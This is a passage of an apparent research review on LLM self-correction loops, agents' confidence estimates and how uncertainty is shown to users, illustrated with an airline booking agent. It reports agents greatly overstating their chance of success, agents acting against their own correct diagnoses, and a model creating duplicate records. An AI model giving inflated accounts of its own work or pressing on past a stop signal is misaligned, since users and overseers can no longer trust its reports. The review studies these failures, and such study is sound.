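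The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy because it started with far more right answers to lose. Overall, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

The wording of the request to revise also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it least. Pressing the models to change their answers turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

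Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), used the same two rates to study several newer models. Revision raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, left o4-mini unchanged, and lowered accuracy for the others, including GPT-5. They then told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing anything. Its spoilage rate fell from 2% to 0%, and revision, which had lowered its accuracy by 6.2 points, now raised it by 0.2. This is good evidence that spoilage caused the loss, and that preventing spoilage doesn't by itself repair wrong answers.

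Liu and Meng report that revision was safe only when spoilage was below about 0.5%. That threshold can't be general, because three of the models in the table gained accuracy with spoilage rates between 1.4% and 19.1%. The spoilage rate at which revision stops improving accuracy depends on the repair rate and on how often the first answer is right.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) found that weaker models repaired a larger share of their errors than stronger ones, perhaps because the errors that a strong model still makes are harder. A high repair rate is therefore not a sign of a strong model. The effect of revision also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Self-Refine on Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 repaired a third of their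 wrong answers. GPT-4o spoiled 65% of its right answers but still improved from 17% to 34%, because it had few right answers to spoil. DeepSeek-R1 spoiled 45% of its right answers and fell from 85% to 52%.

### Three recent experiments

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Without outside feedback, Self-Refine raised the average accuracy of several models on all six datasets where it was tested. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on school mathematics and 22.1 points on GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

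Both gains may be partly due to weak first answers. On school mathematics, models asked to reason step by step from the start scored 92.0%, slightly above the 91.7% for Self-Refine. On GPQA, only 18.6% of the first answers were right, below the 25% expected from guessing if the models saw the usual four options. Models already trained to reason at length gained little from the added methods.

The same benchmark gives good evidence that outside feedback matters. Reflexion, a method in which a model writes notes on its failures before retrying, lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 18.8 points without tools. With tools, it raised accuracy by 3.4 points and brought gains on all six datasets where Tie and colleagues tested it.

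In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models 450 programming problems, then ran a loop on the 32 that the models failed most often. After each attempt, the model received the error message or a failed test with the expected output. The loop stopped when a program passed every test, or after ten rounds. Models that reason at length improved much more than the others, and logic errors were harder to repair than crashes or syntax errors. In a trial on ten problems, success levelled off after the eighth round.

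*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested revision with complete and correct feedback. Nineteen models wrote texts with requirements that a program can check, such as an exact word count, certain words in certain positions, or sentences without forbidden words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation. The models could revise each text up to eight times, and the process ended once a draft met every requirement. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the tiny Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

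Better first drafts don't explain these differences. Starting from the same drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 84.6% of the exact-length tasks and Qwen3 14B on 15.8%. Some models barely responded to the feedback. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged whether it was asked to cut ten words or add twenty.

Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of requirement, also repeated an earlier draft exactly. Runs that had repeated themselves by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, which doesn't fit a constant repair rate. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier drafts and feedback from the conversation, many stuck runs stopped repeating themselves, but their final success rate rose only from about 11% to 22% for Llama 3.1 8B and from about 3% to 8% for GLM-4 9B.

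### Why the conclusions differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the experiments are set side by side:

| Experiment | Task | Feedback | When the loop stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | School mathematics and general questions | The model's own | After two rounds, or when the model keeps its answer |
| Tie and colleagues | Questions, mathematics and programming | The model's own, or from tools | After a set number of rounds |
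| Zhang and Kothari | Hard programming problems | Errors and failed tests | At the first program that passes |
| Jiang and colleagues | Texts with exact requirements | Every remaining violation | At the first text that passes |

In the loops run by Zhang and Kothari and by Jiang and colleagues, b is zero by design because the loop delivers a draft as soon as it passes, so the model never revises it. Success therefore cannot fall from round to round, and these experiments measure only repair. Huang and colleagues' loops let the model revise right answers too, so their results also depended on how often revision spoiled them.

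How easy an error is to spot depends on the task. A missing word is obvious to anyone who looks for it, while a false step in a proof may look exactly like a true one. Whether a revision succeeds also depends on the model, even when the feedback is exact. "Exact feedback is not control" describes the smaller models well, but the strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded with such feedback on at least 98.8% of cases of every type tested.

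An airline usually can't stop revising at the first right answer, because it seldom has a way to recognise one. If it stops after a fixed number of rounds, drafts that are already right also get revised, which can make them wrong. If the model decides when to stop, the result depends on how well it judges its own work. A sound test is a better basis for stopping, but SpecBench's longer searches sometimes produced programs that worked only on the visible tests.

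Zhang also tried using a classifier to decide, from the first answer, whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the classifier left accuracy at 56.1%, although revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

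Agents that take actions need a stopping rule even more than agents that only write text. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports the company's own test on 711 business workflows, in which GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5. The newer model found the right information more often, but then went on to create duplicate records or re-enter values. At an airline desk, that could mean charging the customer's card for a second booking.

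### Revising or starting again

A loop that makes ten attempts will usually beat a single attempt, even if the feedback is useless. To find out whether revision itself helps, testers have to compare it with fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute.

Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time on half of the airline's requests and 50% of the time on the other half. After one attempt at each request, 30% have failed. A fresh attempt would succeed on 57% of those failures. If a reliable check identifies the successes, revision is better than a fresh attempt only if it repairs more than 57% of the failures. A round of Self-Refine takes two calls to the model, one for feedback and one for revision. Two fresh attempts would succeed on 79% of the failed requests.

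Zhang and Kothari compared their loop with one attempt, not with ten fresh ones. In trial runs, DeepSeek-R1 solved up to 68.8% of the problems within ten rounds. Ten fresh attempts would solve about the same share if each had an 11% chance of solving any given problem. The feedback may well have helped more than fresh attempts would have, but this comparison isn't enough to tell.

When there is no reliable way to check answers, the fair baseline for revision is a majority vote. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers and revised their own. With nine responses per problem, the debate scored 83.0% on school mathematics and the vote scored 88.2%.

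Even very informative feedback can do little to improve a model's answers if the model can't use it. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, showed small models the right answer to each question they had missed and had them write themselves a hint that didn't reveal it. Retrying with the hints raised accuracy by only 4.4% on average, and a second attempt without hints would presumably have fixed some of the same errors.

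Revising works better than starting over when a draft is long and nearly right. An agent that has written 10,000 lines of code with one failing test would probably need many fresh attempts to get that far again. Most of these experiments used short questions with a single answer, which are the least favourable case for revision.

### How to test a refinement loop

Testers should report accuracy after every round. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after the first round of revision, then rose to 90.0% after the second, so reporting only the second round would have hidden the larger drop. Testers should also choose the stopping rule before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick whichever round happened to score best, which a company can't do with new requests.

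Total accuracy doesn't show how many answers revision corrected and how many it spoiled. In Zhang's mathematics tests, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision, because the procedure kept every original answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, but revision had corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 right ones. Its first attempt ran out of space for reasoning on 650 of the 1,319 problems, so some corrections may have come from a second chance to finish. *CyberCorrect* (2026) proposes further measures, including how often a loop oscillates between answers.

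A better experiment could settle most of the dispute. It would give several current models the same first drafts and randomly assign each draft to one of four treatments: revision without feedback, revision after being told only "right" or "wrong", revision after detailed feedback, and a fresh attempt. Every treatment would have the same budget, which would also cover producing the feedback. The researchers would run each treatment once with a fixed number of rounds and once using a check to determine when to stop. They would judge the results with a separate check that the agents never see.

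Self-correction would be real if revision without feedback beat fresh attempts under the same stopping rule. If telling the model only "right" or "wrong" helped as much as detailed feedback, the benefit of feedback would come from knowing when to try again. The tasks should range from short questions to large programs, since the effect of revision may depend on length. To show with 95% confidence that a revision loop spoils fewer than 1% of right answers, the researchers would need to run it on about 300 right first drafts without spoiling any.

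## Whether agents can tell when they have succeeded

A confidence score that was high for right results and low for wrong ones would let a workflow stop revising at the right time, pick the best of several samples and send doubtful bookings to an employee. Researchers have tried four main ways to get such a score for a run. None works well everywhere, and agents' own statements about whether they succeeded are often far too optimistic.

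### Four ways to score a run

The simplest way to estimate whether an agent has succeeded is to ask the model. For example, after the agent changes a flight, the workflow can give the model a transcript of the run and ask how likely the change is to be correct. This takes one more model call and works even if the provider returns only the model's text. In a variant called P(True), the model answers "True" or "False", and the score is the probability it assigned to "True". This variant works only if the provider reveals that probability.

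Another way uses the probabilities that the model computed while it was writing. If the L tokens of an action had probabilities p₁ to p_L, a common score is their geometric mean,

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L),

which doesn't fall just because the action is long. This needs no extra calls, but the provider has to reveal the probabilities, and somebody has to decide how to combine the steps of a run, for instance by taking the average, the lowest or the last. High token probabilities also don't mean that the action is right. A model can be in no doubt about how to write a cancellation that the fare rules forbid.

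The workflow can also repeat the run and measure how much the runs agree. If the first run searched, cancelled and booked, and a repeat only searched and booked, they share two of three kinds of action and score 2/3. Another model can instead judge whether the two runs reached the same outcome. Three repeats make a request about four times as expensive. Lin and colleagues add that repeating a run may be impossible if it sends a message or deletes a file, because the first run has already changed the conditions for the second. Runs can also agree because they share a mistake, as in majority votes.

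Finally, developers can train a separate predictor on past runs whose outcomes they know. Its inputs might be the number of steps, changes in token probabilities during the run, or the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. Such a predictor takes almost no compute to run, but someone must label the past runs, and usually only people who run the model themselves can read its activations.

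### Predicting 77% and achieving 22%

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models write patches for 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The same models estimated the chance of success at different times. Before the work, a model could read the project's code but not run or change it. During the work, it saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the run. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, either with ordinary instructions or with instructions to look for bugs first.

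| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. The AUROC, which is 0.5 for random scores, was 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and 0.51 to 0.58 afterwards. All three models did slightly worse after seeing the patch, although the differences are within the margin of error. One model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the task depended on the exact name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading a plausible patch, which then failed.

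Agents usually became less confident as they worked, but this was little help in detecting failure. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell in 97% of its runs, and it fell slightly more in the successful ones. Agreement between the models was no better as a guide to success. Before starting, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

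Looking for bugs made the estimates more realistic, but cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. For one patch that failed, an ordinary review estimated an 85% chance of success, while the search for bugs found that a later function would drop the new data, and estimated 25%. However, anything that lowers an overconfident model's estimates will improve its calibration, even if it lowers them equally for good and bad patches. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell almost equally, by 11 points for successes and 12 for failures, and rescaling its original estimates would have improved calibration more. The other two models' estimates fell more for failures than for successes, by 18 points versus 5 for Gemini 3 Pro and 16 versus 8 for Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that the search found real faults, but with 100 tasks the difference could still be due to chance.

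### Better calibration and faulty answer keys

Rabanser and colleagues got more encouraging results when they asked 15 models for their confidence at the end of each run. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA, the benchmark for general assistants, it had not improved noticeably and was worse in some of the newest models.

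Calibration may have improved partly because agents now succeed more often. An agent that always states 90% confidence is overconfident by 60 points if it succeeds 30% of the time, but by only 10 points if it succeeds 80% of the time. In both cases, its stated confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures, so the mixed results on discrimination are better evidence of whether agents can tell when they have succeeded.

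Faulty answer keys can make an agent look overconfident when it isn't. Suppose an agent is right on 80 tasks out of 100 and states 80% on average, but the answer key rejects 20 of its right results. The test then records a success rate of 60%, so the agent seems to be 20 points overconfident. Discrimination appears worse too, because half of the 40 recorded failures are really successes. If the true AUROC is 0.8, and the agent is as confident about the rejected right results as about the accepted ones, the measured AUROC is

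½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65.

Rabanser and colleagues saw this effect when they compared all 50 airline tasks in τ-bench with the 26 that an audit had found to be sound. On the sound tasks, nearly all the agents had better confidence scores, and calibration improved most.

The same problem affects the overconfidence study, because OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. If correct patches always fail on those tasks, and the agents solved them at the same rate as the others, the true success rates would be 50%, 31% and 39%. Overconfidence after the work would then shrink from 38, 55 and 34 points to 23, 46 and 22. This correction is probably too large, since some of the broken tasks have weak tests that accept wrong patches. Faulty tests may therefore explain a good part of the overconfidence, but probably not all of it.

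### Different scores for the same runs

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared three of the four ways on the same runs. They had five models attempt 478 tasks that required several rounds of tool use, including the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. They scored one run per task and repeated each run three times to measure agreement.

| Source of the score | Extra runs | Extra calls | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
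|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Asking the model | 0 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement between actions | 3 | 0 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement between final messages | 3 | 6, to a small language model | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement on the outcome, judged by another model | 3 | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

The averages are biased toward methods with many variants, because they include only the variant that did best for each model and set of tasks. Agreement between actions had four variants and judged agreement had one, so the difference of 0.02 between them means little. Final messages did worst on average, perhaps because a message such as "Your flight has been booked" reads the same whether or not the booking is right.

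An AUROC of 0.7 is useful but modest. Suppose an airline's agent gets 200 of 1,000 requests wrong, and employees have time to review 200. If they pick at random, they will find about 40 of the errors. If they review the 200 with the lowest confidence, they will find about 78 if the AUROC is 0.7 and about 117 if it is 0.85. The last two figures assume that the confidence scores of right and wrong results follow bell curves of equal width.

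Results also varied widely around the averages. When Qwen3.5-9B worked on the telecom tasks, one score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.725 when averaged over all steps, but 0.228 when taken from the first step alone. A value that far below 0.5 means that failed runs usually had higher scores than successful ones. Of 240 combinations of token score, model and task set, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5. The AUROC of P(True) was between 0.75 and 0.85 for every model on one task set, but between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks.

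The airline results are very uncertain because there were only 50 tasks, and four of the five models had either 13 or fewer successes or 13 or fewer failures. None of the five was a leading model. Bouchard and Chauhan recommend starting by asking the model, which takes little computation, and repeating runs if a workflow already does so for other reasons or if errors have serious consequences. They advise companies to check any of these scores on the model and kind of task they plan to use it for.

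### Predictors trained on past runs

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a predictor on 48 features of the token probabilities in a run. The features describe how the probabilities changed from step to step, how much they varied within a step, their values at the start and end, and the length of the run. The predictor is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. With a few hundred labelled runs, it did better than neural networks, which need more data.

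The table compares it with the agent's stated confidence on three of the eight benchmarks. ECE is the average gap between confidence and success rate, so lower is better.

| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, predictor | AUROC, stated | AUROC, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
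| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On the hardest questions, calibration became almost perfect but discrimination barely improved. The predictor had probably learned little more than that the agent usually gets such questions wrong. That helps people decide whether to use the agent for them, but it does little to identify the few right answers.

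In seven of the eight benchmarks, an agent answered questions with the help of tools, so most of this evidence is about answering questions rather than tasks such as changing a booking. The exception is GAIA, which Zhang and colleagues held back as a test. On GAIA, a predictor trained on the other seven was slightly better calibrated than one trained on GAIA itself (an ECE of 0.118 against 0.142), but worse at separating successes from failures (an AUROC of 0.647 against 0.686).

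Predictors were sometimes badly calibrated on kinds of questions they hadn't been trained on. One trained on multiple-choice questions had an expected calibration error of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.031 for one trained on the exam itself. According to *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026), whether a predictor stays calibrated on a new agent system depends on the system, even within a single benchmark. So an airline that changes its model would need to test its predictor again.

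Developers who can read a model's activations may be able to predict success better. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), a predictor based on activations had the best AUROC and the best Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, in all nine combinations of model and environment. Zhang and colleagues' method usually performed much better than a single score based on token probabilities. So the model may contain information about success that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

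Training could also make an agent's stated confidence more reliable. Some developers already train agents by having them attempt each task many times and rewarding the successful runs. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses the outcomes of those attempts to train the agent to state, at each step, its chance of eventual success, so no extra labeling is needed. This made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of whether it would succeed, but the method requires a check that can decide which attempts succeeded.

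### Overconfidence late in a run

A warning is most useful before the agent does something it can't undo. Lin and colleagues therefore asked agents at every step for the probability that the whole run would succeed. The tasks were HotpotQA, in which the agent looks up articles to answer a question, usually in about three steps, and ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. The table shows the agents' stated confidence minus the success rate of the runs that were still going.

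| Model and task | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 points | +83 points |

All four agents were heavily overconfident late in the run, although the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from only 13 observations. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but was worse calibrated on the same questions. Much of the pattern probably arises because runs on harder tasks last longer. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B averaged about 16 steps on the easiest type of task and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. A run that is still going at step 45 is therefore probably failing, but the agents' confidence didn't fall enough to reflect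 this.

Counting steps sometimes predicted success better than asking the agent how confident it was. In ALFWorld, a predictor that used only the step number had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 for Llama-3.1-8B. The agents' stated confidence scored 0.533 and 0.293, respectively. Llama's score was below 0.5, which means it was usually more confident in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, where most runs are about equally long, the step number was nearly useless and Gemini's stated confidence was the better predictor.

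Rescaling can correct the average level of confidence with few labelled runs. On HotpotQA, 25 labelled runs improved calibration in about three quarters of Lin and colleagues' trials, and 200 did so in almost all of them. But the labels did not improve discrimination, the ability to tell successful runs from failed ones. After rescaling, Llama-3.1-8B's confidence in ALFWorld was almost perfectly calibrated only because it had become nearly the same number for every run.

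The agents also rarely detected when they went wrong. ALFWorld includes a planner that can detect when a step moves the agent further from its goal. At the first such step, both models' stated confidence in their action was over 84%. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later regained the lost progress, but fewer than one in ten succeeded, because the agents had used too many of their steps.

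### Correct diagnoses that agents ignore

An agent may find evidence that it should stop and then carry on regardless. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 97 tasks based on industrial quality control. For example, engineers use a capability index to describe how well a process stays within its limits, but the index is meaningless if the process is unstable. An agent should check stability first and, if the check fails, stop or take another route. Many of these decisions appear in versions with different data, so that continuing is right in one and wrong in another, and an agent can't do well by always stopping or always continuing.

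Averaged over 13 models, agents acted correctly in 92% of the decisions where they should have continued, but in only 19% of those where they should have stopped or changed course. They often had the information they needed. In 272 of the decisions where the agent should have stopped or changed course, it reported the correct result for the relevant check, but in 201 of these it still took the wrong route. An agent making this error at an airline desk might read that a ticket is non-refundable and still issue the refund.

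The 19% figure makes the agents' reports look worse than they were, because the benchmark counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent never uses it. Experts who read a sample of reports by 11 of the agents estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the decisions where the agent should have stopped or changed course (interval 31% to 61%).

The default instructions also didn't mention that stopping could count as finishing the task. When Peng and colleagues added this, GPT-6 Astra's share of correct decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%, but its share of correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% with no such loss. The other 12 models stayed below 50%. In a smaller test on genetics, where the instructions set out the protocol, three OpenAI models stopped correctly in 62 of 72 decisions.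 The failure rate depends heavily on the instructions, and a company can lower it by stating when the agent should stop. But nine of the ten errors in the genetics test again followed a correct diagnosis, so a better confidence score alone would not have prevented them.

### How often current models guess

The most recent figures on the leading models come from single questions, not from agents' runs. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The firm they work for, Artificial Analysis, keeps the results up to date. It reports a "hallucination rate", which is

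wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists how often models give a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, on questions they fail to answer correctly. The rate is 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The firm had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort. Some leading models therefore nearly always hold back when they don't know a fact, while others guess at least half the time.

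A high hallucination rate doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it failed to answer correctly, but only 13% of the answers it gave. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, 8%.

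These figures can help someone choose a model for factual questions, but they are weak evidence of how well agents judge their own runs. Recognising that you don't know a fact is different from recognising that step four of a booking went wrong. A run also depends on what the tools return, and the agent may have no way to tell that a database is out of date. Nobody has shown that the models that guess least on factual questions are also the best judges of their own runs.

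### A comparison on shared runs

The existing studies use different models, tasks and answer keys, and ask about success at different times, so nobody can say how much each difference matters. A better study would use several current models and several kinds of task with carefully checked answer keys. It would compute all four kinds of score for the same runs before the work starts, after fixed numbers of steps, and at the end. It would compare the scores with two simple alternatives, the step number and the agent's average success rate, and test trained predictors on agents and kinds of task that were not in their training data.

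Such a comparison would also need many more tasks. With 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues' 95% interval ran from 0.50 to 0.75 for the AUROC of predictions GPT-5.2-Codex made before starting work. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of tasks, so measuring an AUROC to within 0.03 would take about 1,700 tasks. Lin and colleagues found no shared collection of agents' runs that covers several domains and would allow this comparison.

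Even a good AUROC would not show that acting on the score improves results. An airline could test this by having employees review the same number of bookings each day and randomly assigning each day a method for selecting them: the agent's stated confidence, a trained predictor, the number of steps the agent took, or random choice. It would also have to check a random sample of the remaining bookings to estimate how many errors each method missed. If stated confidence caught no more errors than the number of steps, the airline would have no reason to ask the agent how confident it is.

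## How to tell users how sure an agent is, and what they do with it

A confidence score that identifies most of an agent's errors doesn't help unless somebody acts on it. The airline's customer sees only a message on a screen, then accepts the result, rejects it or checks it. A good message leads her to accept correct results, reject wrong ones, and check when it's worth the effort.

### When a check is worth the trouble

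Suppose a result is right with probability p, an error costs L, a check costs c, and the check catches an error with probability d. Checking pays if

(1 − p) × d × L > c.

Suppose an error would cost a customer $400 and a check catches nine errors in ten. A phone call that takes $30 worth of her time is worth making only if the result is less than about 92% likely to be right. A glance at the reservation that costs her 50 cents' worth of time is worthwhile up to about 99.9%. A message can therefore help by making the result quicker to check, as well as by telling her how likely an error is.

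Helping people tell right results from wrong ones is different from raising or lowering their trust. If a warning cuts acceptance from 80% to 60% for right and wrong results alike, people have become more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. Experimenters therefore compare the share of right results that people accept with the share of wrong ones they accept. How much people trust an agent is also a poor predictor of how much they check its work. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) questions the common assumption that people check more only when they trust less.

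### Seven ways to express one doubt

Take the customer whose father is ill, and suppose she wants to swap her basic economy flight. The agent isn't sure that her travel insurance covers the cancellation, and it could express the doubt in any of these ways:

| Form | What the customer might see | Setting of the experiments below |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "I am 70% confident that your insurance covers this." | Chatbots |
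| Label | "Low confidence" | Chatbots |
| Hedged wording | "I think your insurance covers this, but I'm not certain." | Chatbots, and an AI that places puzzle pieces |
| Marks on words or claims | "You have insurance" unmarked, "a parent's illness is covered" in red | Chatbots |
| Several answers | "Covered: 70%. Not covered: 30%." | Decision aids |
| Clarifying question | "Does your policy list illness in the family?" | The puzzle AI and a web agent, with no measured effect on decisions |
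| Handing over | "A colleague will read your policy and reply by 5 p.m." | A decision aid, by calculation |

### Percentages and labels

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The researchers attached high or low confidence to both right and wrong answers.

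The chatbot's confidence indicators had little effect on how accurate people thought its answers were. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62, a difference that explains less than 1% of the variation. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one, and it fell most when the chatbot had expressed high confidence in a wrong answer.

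One reason may be that people don't agree on what the number means. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, people variously took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer is right, the share of the answer that is accurate, or the share that comes from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer. A customer who reads "85% confident" that way will skip a check that another customer would make.

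The experiment measured opinions of a single screenshot, and nobody had to act on the answer. It is good evidence that a small label makes little impression, but weaker evidence about what a customer would do with $400 at stake.

### Marks on words and claims

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured people's decisions. They gave 192 American graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, red shading on doubtful words, or a diagram of the answer's claims with a score for each. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

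Word-level shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points whether the answer was right or wrong, so the shading increased people's trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps people assumed the unshaded words had been confirmed.

The diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced outside checking. With it, people clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without it, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They seem to have skipped mainly the searches that were least likely to help, since with the diagram they still searched on 33.9% of the wrong answers, about the same as the overall rate without it, but on only 15.7% of the right ones.

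Even so, none of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. The scores came from GPT-4o mini, an old and often overconfident model. Each display also used a different method to estimate uncertainty and a different graphic, so the experiment can't separate the effect of finer detail from the effect of, say, a diagram.

Records of ordinary use also suggest that wording has little influence. Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 real exchanges with chatbots in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*. The ratio of users who asked for evidence or confirmation to users who carried on was 1.10 times as high after an answer with uncertain wording as after other answers. The records don't show whether people checked elsewhere. Checking can be hard, since 31.9% of the checkable answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3%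 contained a web address.

### Hedges and precise descriptions

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) provides evidence about an AI that acts. In its puzzle, a person who can see the target pattern tells an AI which piece to place, but can't see the pieces the AI can choose from, so "the pink spiral" may fit two of them. The researchers showed 210 people in the UK recorded moves by the AI, only 36% of which were right, and asked whether they would accept each one.

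| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges that the researchers placed on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges placed by the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

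With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. The AI often just repeated the instruction, much as a booking agent might write "I've changed your flight as you asked". A precise description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones. The AI didn't need to estimate its confidence, because people could compare the description with what they had asked for.

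Hedges helped a lot when the researchers used the answer key to place them, but real agents don't have one. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty were not significantly better than the description alone, and may have been worse. Of these hedges, 69% fell on wrong moves, compared with 64% expected from random placement. When one fell on a right move, 49% of people accepted the move, compared with 87% of those who saw the same move without the hedge.

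The poorly placed hedges would do more damage with a better agent, because they would cast doubt on more right results. Suppose an agent gets 900 of 1,000 bookings right and the acceptance rates stay the same. With precise descriptions alone, customers would hold up 193 right bookings and 43 wrong ones. Adding the hedges would raise those numbers to 359 and 50, so the airline would deal with 166 more needless queries to stop seven more errors. In practice, people would probably accept more bookings as they learned that the agent was usually right.

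The participants judged recordings and couldn't affect what happened next. A description also helps only with mistakes the customer can recognise. She will notice a wrong date, but she can't tell from a precise account of her insurance cover that the agent has misread the policy.

### Several answers, a question or a colleague

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested what happens when people see a probability for every possible answer. They studied decision aids, where the AI recommends and a person decides. In both main experiments, the AI was right on six problems out of ten.

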